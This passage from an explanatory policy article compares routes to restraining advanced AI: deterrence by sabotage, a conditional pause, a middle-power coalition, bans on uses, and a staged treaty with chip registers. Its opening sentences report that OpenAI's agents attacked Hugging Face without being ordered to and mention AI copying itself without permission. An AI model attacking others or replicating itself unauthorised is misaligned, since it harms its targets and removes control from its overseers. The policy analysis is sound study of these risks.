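A more basic problem is that a ban on uses restrains people who give orders, but nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. To prevent such attacks, governments would have to ban capabilities or behaviour, such as an AI copying itself without permission. They would then need to test models before release and would face the same difficulties as with the conditional treaty.

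### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the major powers will restrain each other even without a treaty. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. The threatened country would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and each side would hold back because it expected this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence because they expect it to lead to extreme escalation.

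The sabotage could begin with spies or hackers and end with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides. But it warns that the threats could lead to war, especially if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government would have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting its project go ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres far from cities, which would reduce the deaths from an attack but might also make attacking more tempting.

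Deterrence also depends on knowing when to attack. Satellite images can reveal a missile silo, but they can't show whether the next training run will produce a slightly better chatbot or something far more dangerous. A government could start a needless war by attacking too readily, or act too late by waiting for proof. A treaty with inspections would reduce this uncertainty, so even people who expect to rely mainly on deterrence have good reason to want one.

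### Where each route stalls

The entries below are judgements based on what the three governments had said and done by early December 2026. Britain stands in for the middle powers.

| Route | Washington | Beijing | London | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | Rejects limits on American training | Might consider equal limits, but would resist foreign inspectors | Would probably follow the two leaders | Washington |
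| Conditional pause | Accepts voluntary auditors, not a compulsory pause | Would have to trust American tests of American models | Has an experienced institute but no law to stop a model | Washington |
| Middle-power coalition | Would retaliate | Might welcome pressure on the United States, but not on itself | Would have to threaten its closest ally | London |
| Ban on a few uses | Could accept a narrow deal that leaves training alone | Favours common rules | Would welcome it | Definitions and checks |
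| Deterrence | Would not tolerate Chinese sabotage | Would not tolerate American sabotage | Could not restrain either | The first attack |

MIRI's ceiling is so low that it would erase the American lead, so it is more attractive to Beijing than to Washington. The conditional treaty looks milder, but it could also burden mainly American companies, because the most capable models would probably be the first to fail an audit and most of them are American. Trump could demand that China pause whenever the United States did, but Beijing would have little reason to stop a weaker Chinese model that had passed its own audit.

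Andy Burnham's government already runs the AI Security Institute, so it would probably find the conditional treaty easiest to support. Joining a coalition against Washington would be a far bigger step for Burnham, who has not yet promised to limit AI training in the UK.

### Can one route lead to another?

Most of the routes can be taken in sequence. MIRI's draft includes a staged plan that starts with the declaration on prohibited uses. The United States and China would then open secure channels, tell each other in confidence where their large data centres are, and give notice of major training runs. They would test inspection methods before accepting any limit. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 is a small part of this. Advance notice of large training runs would be a natural next step because neither side would have to slow down.

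The audits in the conditional treaty could come next. They would give governments trained auditors and some experience of judging each other's evidence, both of which a stricter agreement would need. Middle powers could also contribute without confronting anyone, for example by requiring their chip companies to keep records that inspectors could use later.

Amodei's September 2026 plan would bring in authoritarian governments last and keep tight chip controls on China in the meantime. MIRI's plan would make China a founding member. A president could not easily follow both, because Beijing would see Amodei's plan as an attempt to lock in an American lead before talks began.

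Deterrence would work better as a way to enforce a treaty than as a policy before one exists. Governments that expect sabotage will hide or bury their data centres, or guard them with soldiers, which would make later inspections harder. MIRI's draft treaty uses deterrence for enforcement. It allows attacks on projects that break its rules, but the attacker must publicly explain the purpose and stop once the danger is over.

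A drawback of going step by step is that every year of more efficient algorithms and untracked chip sales would make a later limit harder to enforce. A chip register is therefore worth starting early, whichever route governments prefer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went into monitored sites, investigators would only have to search for the older ones, and AI chips usually stay useful for just a few years. The location tracking in the proposed Chip Security Act could help, but a treaty would also require the United States to register the chips in its own data centres and let Chinese inspectors check the list.
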